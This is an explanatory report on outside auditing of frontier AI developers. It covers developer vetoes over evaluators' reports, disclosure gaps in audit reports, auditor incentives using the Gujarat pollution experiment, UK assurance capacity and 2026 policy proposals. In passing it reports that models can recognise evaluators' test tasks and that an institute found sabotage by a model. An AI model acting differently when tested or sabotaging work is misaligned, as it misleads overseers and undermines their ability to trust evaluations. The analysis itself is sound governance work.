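Outside evaluators usually see confidential material, so developers ask to read their reports before publication. In its 2025 review, METR accepted this as reasonable, and Anthropic made no changes. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It did not use this right, and METR only had to rephrase one minor point about the model's training.

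A company that can veto the publication of outside reviews can hide unfavourable ones. If it commissioned five reviews and blocked the two worst, the public would see three favourable ones and might conclude that outsiders always agree with the company. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, since people would have noticed if it never appeared. In future, METR wants companies to be able to remove only sensitive details, and it wants to be able to indicate where they have done so. This would protect trade secrets without letting a company suppress a conclusion.

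Published reports can also omit information that readers need to judge them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and others by outsiders. For each kind of information, they gave each report 2 points for a comprehensive account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none.

| Information | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
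| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review of the evaluation and communication of results | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid them (integrity) | 0.15 |

The reports scored lowest on integrity, which covers the facts that would reveal a conflict of interest. Only three of the 20 reports got any points for it, and all three came from developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research (another testing organisation) and the British institute got none. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, so these evaluators may have been fully independent, but readers could not tell from the reports.

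The proposed remedy is an "audit card", a short structured statement of who did the evaluation, what they examined and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Adding one to a report would take very little work. METR's later reviews already contain much of this information, including the veto.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. Evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

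The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new arrangement and left the others under the old one. For the first group they made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent technical staff measured some of the same emissions again, to check the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

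Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

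The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt an audit and that a regulator can improve those incentives. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because a reform might pay auditors from a central fund but leave out the more laborious checks.

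Other differences limit how far the result applies to AI. The Gujarat auditors measured physical quantities with agreed units and a legal limit, so a second team could show that a reading was wrong. But two competent evaluators of an AI model may disagree because they used different prompts. Gujarat also had many plants and auditors. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and few organisations can test for a given risk, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three evaluators.

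New York City's bias audits of hiring tools are a much closer match, because many employers need an audit and they choose and pay their own auditors. The city could collect a fee from each employer, assign auditors at random and recalculate a sample of the ratios from the original records. It would first have to specify which data auditors may use, because without that rule even an honest auditor could report a meaningless ratio.

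For audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see the next model, and may soften its criticism to keep that access.

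### Too few qualified evaluators

More demand for audits will not help if unqualified firms carry them out. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain selling AI assurance, a broad term for services that measure and communicate whether AI systems are trustworthy. It found that the quality of their work was unclear. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. Firms had difficulty finding people who understood machine learning, law and governance, and the companies they assessed were often unwilling to share information.

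The government compared three ways of showing buyers who is competent:

| Approach | What someone checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills | The training and qualifications are not in place |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way of auditing for bias | A certificate could imply agreement on methods that does not exist |
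| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality | Few standards exist to accredit firms against |

The UK government chose to begin with the individuals who assess AI systems. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with certification or registration to follow. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. UKAS, the national accreditation service, was already running a pilot for firms that certify companies against the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

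The order makes sense because a skilled auditor can adapt when methods change, whereas a certified method may be out of date within a year. But a buyer cannot tell from an auditor's qualification whether a particular audit was any good. The code of ethics was also voluntary, so it would do little about firms that ignore it. Until accreditation is possible, seeing the auditor's method and raw results protects a buyer more than the auditor's qualification does.

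### Independence with immature tests

An outside evaluator may add little if it has only the same unreliable tests as the company. If both use a test that the model recognises, both may get the same misleading result. METR's criticism of Anthropic's tests applies to outsiders too, because a model can recognise METR's tasks as easily as Anthropic's. An outsider's endorsement could even give a weak result more authority than it deserves.

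An outside evaluator can help even if the tests stay the same, because it changes who selects the tests and reports the results. Suppose a faulty product has a 50% chance of passing each of five poor tests, and the results are statistically independent. A company that runs all five and publishes only the best result has a 97% chance of reporting a pass (1 − 0.5⁵). An outsider who chooses one test in advance and must publish the result has a 50% chance of reporting a pass. If the outsider must run all five and publish every result, the product has a 3% chance of passing all five.

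An outside check finds more faults when it uses a different test from the company's. If the company's test misses 30% of faults, and a new test also misses 30% but for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Repeating the company's test would still miss 30%. In practice, the two tests are likely to miss some faults for the same reasons, so the real figure would be between 9% and 30%. This is a reason for outsiders to write their own tests where they can. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set metrics and criteria instead of only checking the company's.

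The published cases support this reply. METR and Anthropic read the same employee survey and reached different conclusions about its value, and the British institute reported refusals as well as sabotage. Neither outside group needed a more advanced science of testing. But an outsider does not gain a pass mark by being independent, so it can only replace the company's opinion with its own, or report the evidence and leave the decision to others.

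### Proposals in late 2026

Political support for outside testing of frontier models has grown, but most of the new proposals are not binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

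Evaluators who work inside a company could spend months observing how it makes decisions, instead of testing one model for a few weeks. They would also get to know the staff and depend on their help, so the rules would have to specify who hires the evaluators, who can remove them and whether they can report directly to the government. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to make evaluation results useful now that key companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

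A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to the text that Politico published in October. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Without a licence or a similar check, a developer could hire the least demanding evaluator it could find. But a strict licence introduced now might exclude good evaluators along with bad ones, since Britain found that the standards and qualifications needed to tell them apart were still missing. A law could start with rules on independence, security and disclosure, which do not depend on mature test methods, and add a competence test for evaluators later.

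California and New York passed their frontier AI laws without the audit requirements in earlier drafts. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. If a company decides for itself when outside testing is appropriate, it can skip testing for the model that most needs it.
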